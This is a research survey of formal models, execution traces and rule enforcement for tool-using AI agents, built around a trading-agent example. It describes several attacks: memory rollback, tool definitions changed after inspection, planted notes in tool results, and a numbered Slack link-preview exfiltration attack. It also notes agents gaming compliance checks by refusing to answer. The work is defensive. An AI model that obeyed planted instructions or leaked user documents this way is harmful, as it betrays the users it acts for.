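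The environment is also hard to track. In one of the paper's examples, an agent copies a sensitive file into a repository and later gives everyone read and write access to the whole repository. Each action may serve the task, but together they expose the file. $E_t$ would contain the exposed file, but the paper's checks evaluate each action separately and do not model how changes accumulate. The paper also leaves open how to handle other people or programs that change the environment while the agent works. The trading agent might see a price of 2,050 dollars and place its order just after other traders have pushed the price to 2,300.

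### Memory that an attacker can roll back

Siu and colleagues include memory in the context but give no rule for how it changes, so their model doesn't determine whether $M_t$ is the memory the agent ought to have at step $t$. *ELEPHANTAGENT* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines what it means for the agent to have the state it ought to have, where this "contextual state" consists of the tool state (names, descriptions, input and output formats, permissions) and the memory (standing instructions, the transcript and the agent's notes).

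Their definition compares the real agent with an ideal reference system that runs where nobody can tamper with it:

1. The user approves an initial contextual state $K_0$.
2. The reference system processes the queries that the real agent completed, in the same order and with the same model outputs and tool results. It also applies any changes to the state that the user approved.
3. This produces the states $K_0, K_1, K_2, \ldots$, and a ledger records the number and hash of each one.

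The real system has contextual state continuity if, whenever it gives the model a contextual state after completing $t$ queries, the number and hash of that state match entry $t$ of the ledger. It may also refuse to continue without violating the property. The reference system receives the same model outputs and tool results as the real agent, so a planted note that arrives through `price_feed` enters the memory of both. The property rules out only changes made outside the agent's normal operation.

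One such change is a rollback. In a test by Jin and colleagues, an organisation's memory file first approved an outside company's code-review service, but a later version barred that service from receiving confidential code. The attacker stopped the agent and restored the earlier version, which contained nothing forged or malicious. In all ten trials, the unprotected agent sent a confidential patch to the barred service. An agent using a third-party implementation of *MemLineage* (2026), a defence that signs each memory entry, did the same because the old entries still had valid signatures. With continuity checks, none of the ten attacks succeeded, because the latest hash was in a ledger the attacker could not reach.

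The pair $(\mathsf{Core}, \mathcal{T})$ cannot represent this failure because nothing in it marks one memory as the latest. A host that restores old memory gives the same Core a different starting transcript with the same authorised tools, and every later step can be genuine.

To enforce continuity, the harness and the service that keeps the ledger both run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), isolated hardware that can attest which program it runs. The checks must also cover every path by which text reaches the model. Jin and colleagues searched the source code of DeepSeek's agent harness for these paths and found that a tool definition could change after inspection but before use. In four controlled tests, the altered definition got through every time until they added another check. On coding tasks, the full system took 2 to 7 per cent longer than the original, after adjusting for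 variation in the model's response time.

Continuity does not extend to the environment. If the trading agent crashes after buying 1 ETH but before the ledger records the query, a repeated request may buy another. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it to the tools, which can refuse requests they have already carried out. Ordinary working files are also outside the contextual state. When the researchers planted an instruction in such a file, the continuity check passed in all ten trials, and the agent later read the instruction as a tool result.

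### Authority passed from agent to agent

Siu and colleagues limit their model to one agent acting for one user. In many systems, an orchestrating agent splits a task among sub-agents. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes how the link between a tool call and the user can then be lost. The orchestrator passes on only part of the task description, and the sub-agent calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user.

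In Muruaga's scheme, the chain along which authority passes is a sequence of principals $p_0, p_1, \ldots, p_n$, beginning with the human $p_0$. Each has a scope $(R, A, D, X)$, which lists permitted resources, permitted types of action, permitted classes of data and prohibited pairs of action types. The recipient's new scope $(R', A', D', X')$ combines the delegator's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

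$$R' = R \cap R_{\mathrm{role}}, \quad A' = A \cap A_{\mathrm{role}}, \quad D' = D \cap D_{\mathrm{role}}, \quad X' = X \cup X_{\mathrm{role}}.$$

Suppose an orchestrator may read and trade on Alice's two accounts, and it delegates research to an analyst agent whose role permits reading any customer's trading account. The analyst may then only read Alice's trading account. Prohibited pairs of actions accumulate with each delegation, so if the orchestrator is banned from combining confidential reads with external email, the analyst is too.

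Each principal also has a budget. Infrastructure assigns every resource $r$ a number $\mathrm{blast}(r)$ between 0 and 1 for its contribution to possible damage. If $\beta_{\max}$ is a principal's ceiling and $\beta_{\mathrm{used}}$ the amount already consumed, the resources within its reach are

$$BR(p_i) = \{\, r \in R(p_i) : \mathrm{blast}(r) \le \beta_{\max}(p_i) - \beta_{\mathrm{used}}(p_i) \,\}.$$

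Muruaga proves that $BR(p_i) \subseteq BR(p_{i-1})$ at every link. The permitted resources can only shrink, the ceiling cannot rise, and the recipient starts with at least the delegator's consumption, so the recipient has no more budget left than the delegator and can reach only what the delegator could. By induction, this holds along the whole chain. An operator can then ask how much an attacker could reach by taking over the analyst, which the pair cannot express because it contains only one agent.

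Muruaga's proof requires the recipient's consumption to be at least the delegator's, so what the orchestrator consumes after delegating must also count against the analyst. Suppose both ceilings are 1, and the orchestrator has consumed 0.2 when it delegates to the analyst. It then consumes another 0.5, which leaves it with 0.3. If the analyst's counter still shows 0.2, the analyst has 0.8 left and can reach a shared resource rated 0.6 that the orchestrator no longer can.

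The theorem also allows the reachable set to stay the same at every link, so it gives little protection if every role is broad. Someone has to define the roles, classify the tools by type of action and choose the damage ratings. Muruaga tested 99 scenarios with chains of two to eight links, and all had the expected outcome. These scenarios test whether the implementation follows the model, not whether an organisation has chosen sensible values.

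Comparing authority can be difficult. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also requires the recipient's purpose to be no broader than the delegator's, and lowers the permitted number of further delegations at each link. A program can easily check whether one set of operations contains another, but it is less obvious whether "review the tax position" is narrower than "manage the portfolio". *Overlaying Governance* (2026) acknowledges that the ordering of scopes generally still depends on the domain. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that a model may choose the initial scope, in which case cryptography only prevents later recipients from enlarging it.

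Permissions can also change after delegation. If Alice withdraws the orchestrator's access while the analyst is working, the analyst should lose access too. *AgentCap* (2026) therefore checks the signature and revocation status of every link, from the last agent back to the root, without relying on earlier checks. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) separates the maximum authority an agent has received from the part it may currently use, so a system can restrict the analyst before anyone revokes its credential. Most of these designs follow the rule that authority should narrow at every link, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* cautions that this rule comes from a few early sources and is not yet a consensus.

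### Can the pair absorb the additions?

One could try to keep the pair and treat memory as a tool. Suppose the trading agent stores the user's limit as 2,100 dollars and later replaces it with 1,900. Numbering the calls, as for `price_feed`, allows reads before and after the change to return different limits. It would also allow a read to return 2,900, because nothing connects a read to the preceding write. A faithful memory tool must depend on all earlier calls:

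$$r_k = \mathsf{memory}(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_k).$$

This works for a memory that only this agent writes to, provided the numbering continues from one run to the next. A rollback then counts as a wrong reply. To detect it, a verifier needs the earlier writes, or a hash of them, from a source other than the host. In Jin and colleagues' system, that source is the ledger.

Modeling memory as a tool still leaves out some behavior. Grigor and colleagues' theorem assumes that tool services behave as specified, so it doesn't rule out a rollback by a memory service. A memory tool also supplies text only when the model calls it, whereas DeepSeek's harness loads a file of standing instructions without the model requesting it.

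*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows that memory can work as an interface if its operations have more structure than functions on strings. The agent uses memory through seven fixed operations, including `recall`, which returns readable text if the content is trusted and an opaque reference otherwise. The paper proves that every argument reaching a sensitive tool is either something the user typed or an exact value that the user confirmed for that tool. Lean 4, a proof-checking program, has verified this result for a single user. The theorem assumes that the system displays values faithfully and that a confirmation really authorises the value shown. It also doesn't tie a confirmation to the rest of the call. If the user confirms a wallet address for `withdraw` while sending 10 dollars, and types "5000" for some other purpose, the theorem doesn't rule out a withdrawal of 5,000 dollars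 to that address.

The environment is harder to treat as a set of tools because other people act on it too. The exchange's replies depend on other traders' orders as well as the agent's own calls. Tools also share state. After `place_order` succeeds, `balance` should report less cash, but modelling them as two separate functions omits this connection. One could merge all the tools into a single tool, `world`, which takes an operation and its input. Every agent would then have the form $(\mathsf{Core}, \{\mathsf{world}\})$, and the set of tools would no longer show which agents can withdraw money.

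A sub-agent can also appear as a tool, such as `ask_analyst`, which takes a question and returns an answer. If the analyst can place orders, the trading agent can buy ETH by asking the analyst to do it, even if `place_order` is not in $\mathcal{T}$. The trading agent's trace would contain only the question and the answer. Permissions can also be built into a tool, as when `place_order` rejects large orders, but then finding out what the agent may do requires examining the tool's code.

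The pair can therefore imitate most of these systems by hiding the additions inside tools. For authenticating an output this may be enough, provided someone can verify those tools. Properties about users' rights, current memory or a sub-agent's reach need the hidden parts as separate components. The models represent them as follows:

| Model | Language model | Tools | Memory | Environment | Permissions | Several agents |
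|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grigor and colleagues | Probabilistic function | Functions on strings | Transcript only | No | Set of authorised tools | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Deterministic policy | Actions | No | Only through observations | Rules outside the tuple | No |
| *Think Twice Before You Act* | Sampled policy | Tools with descriptions | Yes, with an update rule | Black box that runs tools | No | No |
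| Siu and colleagues | Sampled policy | Actions | Yes, without an update rule | State with non-deterministic changes | Graph and authenticated sources | No |
| Jin and colleagues | Outputs taken as given | Descriptions and formats | Yes, with a ledger | Only through tool results | Part of the tool state | No |
| Muruaga | Untrusted, not modelled | Types of action | Action history of one session | Resources with damage ratings | Scopes and budgets | Chain of principals |

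## What an execution trace records and leaves out

The models above describe what an agent can do in general. To check whether one particular run broke a rule, a verifier also needs an exact description of that run. Grigor and colleagues supply one in Definition 4.4, where an execution trace of an agent is the finite sequence of steps

$$\tau = ((y^{(0)}, T^{(0)}), (y^{(1)}, T^{(1)}), \ldots, (y^{(n)}, T^{(n)})).$$

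Here $y^{(j)}$ is the text that the model outputs at step $j$. $T^{(j)}$ is a set of triples $(t_i, x_i, r_i)$, one for each tool call at that step, giving the tool's name, its input and its result. The trading agent's purchase at 2,050 dollars has three steps, which the definition numbers from 0:

```
τ = ( ( "", { (price_feed, "ETH", "2050") } ),
      ( "", { (place_order, "buy 1 ETH", "bought 1 ETH at 2050") } ),
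      ( "I bought 1 ETH at 2,050 dollars.", { } ) )
```

### Rebuilding what the model read

The trace contains no transcripts, although the model's output at each step depends on the transcript it read. A reader has to rebuild them. If $h^{(0)}$ is the starting transcript and $U$ is the agent's update rule, then

$$h^{(j+1)} = U(h^{(j)}, y^{(j)}, T^{(j)}).$$

For the trading agent, $U$ appends the output and then each call with its result, so applying $U$ after step 0 gives the text the model read before it placed the order. A verifier can then check, for each step, whether the model produced the recorded output from the rebuilt text. In the scheme of Grigor and colleagues, the verifier accepts an output only if the rebuilt transcript is consistent.

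Definition 4.4 leaves out $h^{(0)}$, so the calculation has no starting point. Suppose the agent buys 1 ETH at 2,300 dollars. The purchase is correct if the user's limit was 2,900 dollars and a mistake if it was 2,100, but the trace is the same in both cases. The trace also would not show that a host had secretly told the model to ignore the limit. The simplest repair is to put $h^{(0)}$ at the front of the trace. If the instructions are confidential, the trace could contain their hash instead, but a reader could not rebuild any transcript until the host showed her the text.

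A user message sent partway through a run causes the same problem. If the user writes "make it 2 ETH" after the first price check, her message enters the transcript, but Definition 4.4 has no place for it because it is neither model output nor a tool result. Either each step needs a field for new messages, or each new message has to start a new trace whose $h^{(0)}$ is the whole conversation so far.

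The trace must also include calls that the harness refused. $T^{(j)}$ contains results, which do not exist when the model produces its output. A verifier must therefore remove the results and compare the remaining pairs $(t, x)$ with the calls the model requested. Suppose the model requests `withdraw`, the harness refuses, and the trace lists only calls that ran. The comparison then fails even though the host is honest, because the trace omits a call the model requested. Listing the refused call with the harness's error message as its result avoids this failure.

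### Transcripts, logs, reasoning and the real run

A transcript and a trace can each contain information that the other lacks. The trading agent's transcripts contain the tool descriptions, which Definition 4.4 omits from the trace. After the harness summarises a long conversation, the newest transcript may lack the old prices, which are still in the trace.

An operator's log is a file in which a program records parts of a run. It may include times and costs, which Definition 4.4 lacks, and it may omit the model's outputs. It can also be wrong. For example, if the harness crashes after sending an order but before logging it, the log will be missing a call that was part of the run. A log is therefore evidence about a trace, and a verifier has to decide how much to trust it.

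Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The recorded output $y^{(j)}$ need not contain this reasoning, because the company that serves the model may withhold it or return only a summary. In *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records*, Birkholz, Heldt and Steele (2026) propose a common record format to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Their format allows the text of a reasoning entry to be empty and has a separate field for an encrypted version. When only the encrypted version is recorded, they note, auditors depend on the provider's cooperation. If the harness sends the encrypted reasoning back to the model at the next step, the trace must contain it, because the reader needs it to rebuild the next transcript even if she cannot decrypt it.

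Even when the model's reasoning is readable, it may not be what caused the agent's action. If the model writes "2,050 is below 2,100, so I will buy", the trace shows that the model wrote this sentence, but not that the comparison led to the order. Birkholz and colleagues give as one reason for keeping records that the reasoning an agent displays can differ from what actually produced its action.

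Somebody could also type out the trading agent's three steps without running any agent. In a footnote, Grigor and colleagues require that an output come from an actual run and not from a plausible trace constructed offline. Definition 4.4 cannot express this requirement, because the genuine trace and the invented one are the same sequence of strings. "Valid trace" can therefore mean a trace that the agent could have produced or one that it did produce, and establishing the second requires evidence from outside the trace. A signature alone does not provide that evidence. In the proposal for the record format, Birkholz and colleagues write that a valid signature shows who produced a record and does not guarantee that its contents are true, although slides for the IETF's 125th meeting promote the format as "cryptographic proof that recorded = actual behavior".

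### Traces designed for one question

Other researchers record different fields, depending on what they want to find out. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, check whether an agent followed a required procedure. In their example, an agent answers the same question about some code twice and gives the same answer both times. In one run it first calls `search`, `read_file` and `grep`, while in the other it makes no such calls and answers from memory. They record step $i$ as

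$$c_i = (n_i, a_i, r_i, i),$$

which contains the tool's name, its arguments, its result and the step's number. Totals such as token counts go into a separate record. The model in their framework also produces a thought at every step, but the tuple has no field for it. It has no field for the final answer either. One of their rules requires every file path, identifier and number in the answer to appear in some tool result, so checking it requires either a separate copy of the answer or an agent that submits its answer through a tool call.

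*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) records where each tool-call argument came from in order to detect planted instructions. Its trace is $(u, c_1, \ldots, c_n)$, where $u$ is the user's prompt and each $c_i$ is a tool call with its result. Each argument has a name, a value, a set of sources (the prompt or earlier calls) and a type of derivation ("verbatim", "derived" or "generated"). Suppose `price_feed` returns a note containing an instruction to buy 50 ETH, and the trading agent places the order. An accurate record would give the call to `price_feed` as the source of the 50, whereas the 1 in a normal order comes from the prompt. A trace under Definition 4.4 would contain the note and the order but no link between them.

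The agent reports these sources itself. Sequeira and colleagues add instructions to its system prompt and extra fields to its tools, then remove those fields before a tool runs. They do not fully trust the reports. A model that obeys a planted note might also name the wrong source. If the model claims to have copied the 50 verbatim from the prompt, a reader can search the prompt for it, but a search cannot confirm that the model derived a number from a particular source. The trace also omits the agent's final response, because the defence only intercepts tool calls. Sequeira and colleagues therefore exclude attacks that change only the response, for example by adding a phishing link.

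None of these traces shows what happened outside the agent. *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* adds this information in its evaluation framework, RAS-Eval. Besides the call and return events, a RAS-Eval trace contains a second sequence, $(\sigma_0, \ldots, \sigma_m)$, which gives the state of the environment at the start and after each completed call. Copying a whole file system or database after every call would be impractical, so RAS-Eval records only the facts its rules refer to. It collects them with four read-only operations: reading a file, listing files whose names match a pattern, searching text and running a shell command. This keeps the record small, but nobody can use it later to test a rule about any other part of the environment.

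### Formats for deployed agents

A company's records must work with software from many suppliers and often satisfy regulators. Birkholz and colleagues compared eleven regulatory and industry frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, and designed a record format around an ordered list of entries. Each entry is a message, a tool call, a tool result, a piece of reasoning or a system event, such as a change of permissions. The record must also name the model and its provider. It can hold much of what Definition 4.4 lacks, including the user's messages, identifiers that link tool results to calls, timestamps, the working directory and the sandbox.

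Most of these fields are optional, however, so a record can comply with the format and still be useless for rebuilding a transcript. A tool call needs only a name and an input, so two open `place_order` calls may lack the identifiers needed to match them with their confirmations. Even an empty list of entries satisfies the format. The format also has no dedicated field for tool descriptions, though developers may add their own.

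The proposal is still a draft. Birkholz and colleagues published the first version in February 2026, and it expired on 29 August. The second version is dated 31 August. IETF drafts are valid for at most six months, and the IETF considers it inappropriate to cite them except as work in progress. Among other changes, the second version uses milliseconds for all numeric timestamps, where the first used seconds in one passage and milliseconds in another.

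Birkholz and colleagues recommend keeping records for at least 12 months, even though messages and tool results may contain passwords, health information and other personal data. An operator could delete the personal data after the legal minimum period and keep only cryptographic commitments to it, such as hashes. Slides for the IETF's 126th meeting present an extension that can remove a single reasoning entry containing personal information and keep the rest of the trace. Both methods protect the user but prevent a reader from rebuilding any transcript that contained the deleted text.

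Many operators already monitor their software with OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises monitoring data. Its basic unit is the span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for a call to a model, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, invoking a workflow and executing a tool. According to OpenObserve, a monitoring company, the standard fields cover the model's name, its provider and token counts. Operators have to turn on recording for prompts and responses separately, because these often contain personal information. A default record could therefore show that the model and `place_order` ran, but not what the user had asked for.

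An operator who switches content on can record the transcripts directly. *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post on the developer forum of the software company Vercel, lists fields for the model's input messages, its output messages and the tool definitions. With these, a reader has much less to rebuild, but storage grows quickly because each transcript repeats the previous one. Suppose the opening text has 2,000 tokens, each step adds 500, and the agent calls the model 200 times. A trace that includes the opening text has

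$$2{,}000 + 200 \times 500 = 102{,}000$$

tokens. The 200 transcripts together have

$$200 \times 2{,}000 + 500 \times (0 + 1 + \cdots + 199) = 10{,}350{,}000$$

tokens, about a hundred times as many.

OpenTelemetry's conventions are also still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) reports that they still had "Development" status in May 2026. It describes how version 1.37 reworked the format for chat history, version 1.38 added tool definitions, and version 1.41 required a tool span's name to include the tool's name. TrueFoundry, which sells software for running AI systems, reports that the conventions now have their own repository and are still in development. A program that checks security properties on these records therefore needs to identify which version of the conventions they follow.

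| | Opening instructions | Model's text | Order of calls | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grigor and colleagues | No | Output of each step | Between steps only | No |
| Elkoussy and Perez | No | No | Numbered steps | No |
| Sequeira and colleagues | User's prompt | No | Sequence of calls | No |
| RAS-Eval | No | No | Separate call and return events | Facts that the rules mention |
| Birkholz and colleagues | Optional | Optional | Ordered list, optional times | Optional working directory and sandbox |
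| OpenTelemetry | Optional | Optional | Start and end times | No |

### The same trace with different effects

Suppose `place_order` returns "order accepted" on both Monday and Tuesday. An hour later, Monday's order goes through at 2,050 dollars. On Tuesday the price jumps, and the order expires without a purchase. If the outputs, calls and results are otherwise the same, both runs have the same trace under Definition 4.4 and under the definitions of Elkoussy and Perez and of Sequeira and colleagues. The RAS-Eval paper describes a similar case, in which malicious code tries to download malware with the program `curl` but fails because the machine does not have `curl`.

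A reading of the user's ETH balance would distinguish Monday from Tuesday if it were taken late enough. RAS-Eval takes its last reading after the last completed call, when both orders were still open. A reading two hours later would add only a few bytes to the trace, but everyone with access to the trace could see how much ETH the user owns. Recording only the order's final status, "filled" or "expired", would also distinguish the two days and would reveal less.

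### Parallel calls

Suppose the model requests two calls in the same step: `cancel_all`, which cancels all the user's open orders, and `place_order` with the input "buy 1 ETH". The harness runs them in parallel, and the exchange replies "done" and "order accepted". The user has an open order if the exchange processed the cancellation first, and none if it processed the cancellation second. The set $T^{(j)}$ is the same either way. Numbering the calls does not help if the harness assigns the numbers, because the exchange may process the calls in a different order.

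Recording calls and returns as separate events sometimes makes it possible to tell which action happened first. If `cancel_all` returned before the harness sent the order, the cancellation came first. But if both calls were open at once, either could have taken effect first, regardless of which reply arrived first, because replies can overtake each other on the network. Timestamps from the harness have the same limitation.

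A sequence number in each of the exchange's replies, showing the order in which it processed requests, would settle the matter. The number takes up almost no space. A separate counter for each account is better than one shared by all customers, because a shared counter would also reveal how many requests the exchange had processed between a customer's own. Precise timestamps would reveal more. Birkholz and colleagues warn that observers can match the timing of records with outside events, and on an exchange that publishes its trades, a timestamp could be enough to identify the user's trade.

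### A tool that does more than it reports

In the main example of RAS-Eval, an agent editing documents runs a script named `audit.py`. The script does its advertised job but also creates an unauthorised directory, `/tmp/harness/`, which a later cleanup step removes. The textual log records only that the script ran, and the directory is gone by the end. Checking for the directory after each call detects the violation.

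This check works because the directory still exists when the call returns. If the script created and deleted the directory within a single call, readings taken between calls would miss it, but a log of every file operation would include it. Such logs can become very large, and even the file names in them may reveal what the user is working on.

A tool can also leak data without changing any file. Suppose `place_order` is a program on the user's machine that places the order but also sends her trading history to an advertiser. A list of outgoing connections, with the destination and number of bytes sent, would expose the contact with the advertiser, but it would also show anyone who reads the trace which services the agent uses. A hash of the program's code takes only 32 bytes and reveals much less. It identifies the exact version of the program, so someone with a copy can find out what it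 is able to do, but it doesn't show what the program did in this run.

Neither field reveals the leak if the exchange itself passes the history on. The user's machine connects only to the exchange, as it should, and the user cannot hash the programs on the exchange's servers. Evidence of the leak would have to come from the exchange or the advertiser.

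## Security properties that one trace can show to be broken

To decide whether the trading agent broke a rule, a verifier with a complete and accurate trace of its run also needs a rule as exact as the trace. Computer scientists define a property as a set of traces. For example, "no order before a price has been read" is the set of traces that either contain no call to `place_order` or contain a call to `price_feed` before the first call to `place_order`. A run satisfies a property if its trace is in the set. An agent satisfies the property if every trace it can produce is in the set, so a single trace can prove that an agent breaks a rule but not that the agent always follows the rule.

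### Safety and liveness

If the agent orders ETH and only then reads the price, nothing it does later can repair the violation. In the definitions that Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider gave in the 1980s, this makes the rule a safety property. A property $P$ is a safety property if every trace $\tau$ outside it has a bad prefix, a finite beginning $\sigma$ that no continuation $\rho$ can bring back into $P$:

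$$\tau \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists\, \sigma \sqsubseteq \tau \;\; \forall \rho : \; \sigma \cdot \rho \notin P.$$

Here $\sigma \sqsubseteq \tau$ means that $\tau$ begins with $\sigma$, and $\sigma \cdot \rho$ is $\sigma$ followed by $\rho$. By contrast, a property is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. "The agent eventually reports every order to the user" is a liveness property because the agent could still send the report, however long it has stayed silent.

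Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "the agent buys exactly 1 ETH" combines "the agent never buys more than 1 ETH" with "the agent eventually buys at least 1 ETH". "Safety" is a technical term here, so "never tell the user about an order" is also a safety property. An agent that never calls a tool satisfies both the rule about prices and the 1 ETH limit.

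Schneider later proved that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if it watches one run, can only stop that run, and must not stop a run that keeps the rule. If a run breaks the rule, the monitor has to stop it after some finite prefix. Its decision depends only on that prefix, so it would also stop every other run that begins the same way. Those runs must all break the rule too, because the monitor never stops a run that keeps it. Every run that breaks the rule therefore has a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property.

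A monitor that works by stopping the agent can enforce only safety properties, and not all of them. For example, "The exchange never fills an order at more than 2,100 dollars" is a safety property, but once the agent has sent an order, the monitor cannot stop the exchange from filling it at 2,300. Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property, but the monitor may still be unable to enforce it. If the agent must report each order within two steps, a second step without a report completes a bad prefix, and stopping the agent at that point does not send the report.

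### Checking a temporal formula

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a common notation for such properties. It combines statements about single steps with operators such as $\mathsf{G}$ (at every step from now on), $\mathsf{F}$ (at this step or a later one) and $\mathsf{W}$ (weak until). If *order* and *price* stand for steps that call the two tools, the rule about prices becomes

$$(\neg\, \textit{order}) \;\mathsf{W}\; \textit{price}.$$

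The formula is true of a trace if the agent places no order before it first reads a price. If the agent never reads a price, the formula is still true as long as it never places an order. The ordinary until, $\mathsf{U}$, would also require the agent to read a price eventually, which is a liveness requirement.

Elkoussy and Perez's AgentLTL framework extends LTL with variables for data. Suppose an agent must read the price of every currency it orders. The checker extracts the ordered currencies from the trace, substitutes each one into the formula and evaluates each resulting formula separately. Because it works on a recorded trace, it gives the same verdict each time it checks that trace, however random the model was.

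Translating the rule about prices into AgentLTL takes some care. Its basic statement $\mathsf{Called}(t)$ is true if tool $t$ occurs anywhere in the trace, not at one particular step. With $\mathsf{Called}$ in place of *order* and *price*, the formula above would accept an agent that orders first and checks the price afterwards. A different predicate, $\mathsf{Before}$, compares the first occurrences of two tools, but it is false if either tool never runs. It would therefore report a violation when the agent reads a price of 2,300 dollars and correctly buys nothing. The rule has to allow for that case explicitly:

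$$\neg\mathsf{Called}(\text{place\_order}) \;\lor\; \mathsf{Before}(\text{price\_feed}, \text{place\_order}).$$

A harness can also use the formula to block a proposed call if appending it to the trace so far would produce a bad prefix. It can check formulas without bad prefixes, such as $\mathsf{F}\,\textit{report}$, only after the run has ended.

Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve kinds of procedure, with loops, branches and up to 50 required calls. The tools did integer arithmetic and had uninformative names such as `tool_a`. For each task, a program generated the rules from a correct reference run. The compliance score is the weighted share of rules that a trace satisfies:

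$$1 - \frac{\text{total weight of the violated rules}}{\text{total weight of all rules}}.$$

Each model made 360 runs without blocking and 360 under each of two kinds of enforcement. The first kind blocked any call that violated a rule and warned the model. The second did the same and also ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

| Model | Compliance without blocking | With blocking and warning | With termination | Correct answers without blocking |
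|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% |

Warnings improved compliance for five models and slightly reduced it for two. The last column shows why traces need checking as well as answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro nearly always answered correctly but passed only 15.3 per cent of the checks on the overall order of its calls.

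These numbers measure how well models follow procedures, not how secure they are. A trading agent that breaks only one of twenty equally weighted rules, the limit on order size, scores 0.95, but the user may end up owning 50 ETH. In warning mode, if the model immediately repeats a blocked call with the same arguments, the harness treats the repeat as a deliberate override and runs the call. An attacker could exploit this just by planting a note that tells the model to try again.

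An agent can also achieve a high compliance rate by doing nothing. In a separate experiment, Elkoussy and Perez asked three models where certain functions were defined in 16 software projects, and checked the answers against their rule that names and numbers must come from tool results. Instructing the models to answer only from retrieved evidence raised the pass rate, but for the two larger models this was mostly because they refused to answer, and a refusal contains no names to check.

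### Rules with a response attached

The language of Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec, couples each rule to a response. A rule has a trigger (an event such as a planned tool call), a list of conditions, and one or more actions that the program takes if all the conditions hold. For the trading agent, one could write:

```
rule @price_before_order
trigger place_order
check !price_already_read
enforce stop
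end
```

A programmer has to supply `price_already_read` as a function that searches the trajectory. A rule can stop the agent, prompt the user for confirmation, carry out a predefined action, or have the language model reconsider. The last option offers no guarantee, because an attacker who has misled the model once may do so again.

A program that can run a predefined action can do more than Schneider's kind of monitor. For example, a rule that runs when the agent finishes could send the missing report itself, so the user learns about her order even though the model never mentioned it. David, Guarnieri and Gervais (2026) point out in *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* that monitors that can edit a run can enforce some properties that are not safety properties.

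Wang and colleagues tested their rules on three types of agent. The rules cut the share of hazardous tasks that a simulated household robot completed to zero in all ten categories, from as much as 78.57 per cent for tasks that break or drop things. The robot's success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.62 to 54.26 per cent. For a self-driving system, the rules prevented violations in all eight traffic scenarios. Evaluating the rules' conditions took under 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 25.4 seconds for a code agent's run.

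The code agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories. The paper reports that the rules intercepted over 90 per cent of the risky cases, but that figure depends on which cases are counted. The agent tried to run Python 422 times, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79 per cent. They flagged nothing in two categories, where Wang and colleagues inspected the agent's code and found that it did not contain the requested bug. Without those two categories, the rate is 91 per cent. Among the remaining categories, the rules did worst on side-channel vulnerabilities, flagging 3 of 25 attempts. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the results do not show how well such rules cover risks that nobody has described in advance.

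### A message that leaks through its preview

In *AI Agents with Formal Security Guarantees*, Balunović, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues (2024) describe a danger that is easy to leave out of the rules. Their company, Invariant Labs, built an analyser that checks an agent's trace before each tool call. In their example, a user asks an agent to read customer feedback in a spreadsheet and send her a summary on Slack. The trace contains three actions that look harmless: the agent reads the sheet, summarises it, and sends the user a message.

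The attack works as follows:

1. An attacker submits feedback that tells the agent to include a link in its summary. The link's address must point to the attacker's website and contain an encoded copy of the document.
2. The agent follows the instruction and sends the summary to its user.
3. Slack automatically requests the linked page in order to show a preview.
4. The attacker's server records the requested address, and the attacker decodes the document from it.

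The attack does not require the user to click on anything. Balunović and colleagues showed that it worked on two widely used agent systems, whose providers then fixed the problem. They also tested a prompt injection detector on five lines of feedback. It flagged a harmless line that mentioned a token and missed the attack.

A rule might forbid the agent to send spreadsheet data to anyone outside the company. If the rule treats `send_slack_message` as sending text to its named recipient, the attack does not violate it, because the only recipient is the user. The request that leaks the document comes from Slack, so it is not in the agent's trace. The rule's description of the tool is wrong, so a better checking algorithm would not help.

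The rule of Balunović and colleagues describes the tool correctly and raises an error if the agent has read a Google document or spreadsheet and then tries to send a Slack message with link previews switched on. This blocks the attack whatever words the attacker uses. It also blocks harmless messages, because the rule tests for a flow of information only by checking whether one event came before the other. For example, a message reading "I'm done" counts as a possible leak if the agent has opened a spreadsheet. Slack shows previews by default, so the rule has to cover calls that omit the preview setting as well as calls that switch it on.

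### A proof by induction on the trace

A rule that blocks bad calls one at a time can guarantee something about every possible run. The usual method is to find an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and that no permitted step can make false. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) uses this method for a system in which the model must submit each action as structured data. An ordinary program translates the data into a logical formula. The Z3 solver then checks whether the current state $s_k$, the proposed action $j_{k+1}$, and the safety rules $\Phi$ can all be true together. If they cannot, the system blocks the action.

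Applied to the trading agent, let $s_k$ be the total amount of ETH that it has ordered after $k$ requests, and let $\Phi$ be the rule that this total never exceeds 1. The proof is an induction on the length of the trace:

1. At the start, $s_0 = 0$, so the rule holds.
2. Assume that $s_k \le 1$ and that the model now requests a further $x$ ETH, where $x$ is positive.
3. If the solver finds a contradiction, the system blocks the order. The total stays the same, so $s_{k+1} = s_k \le 1$.
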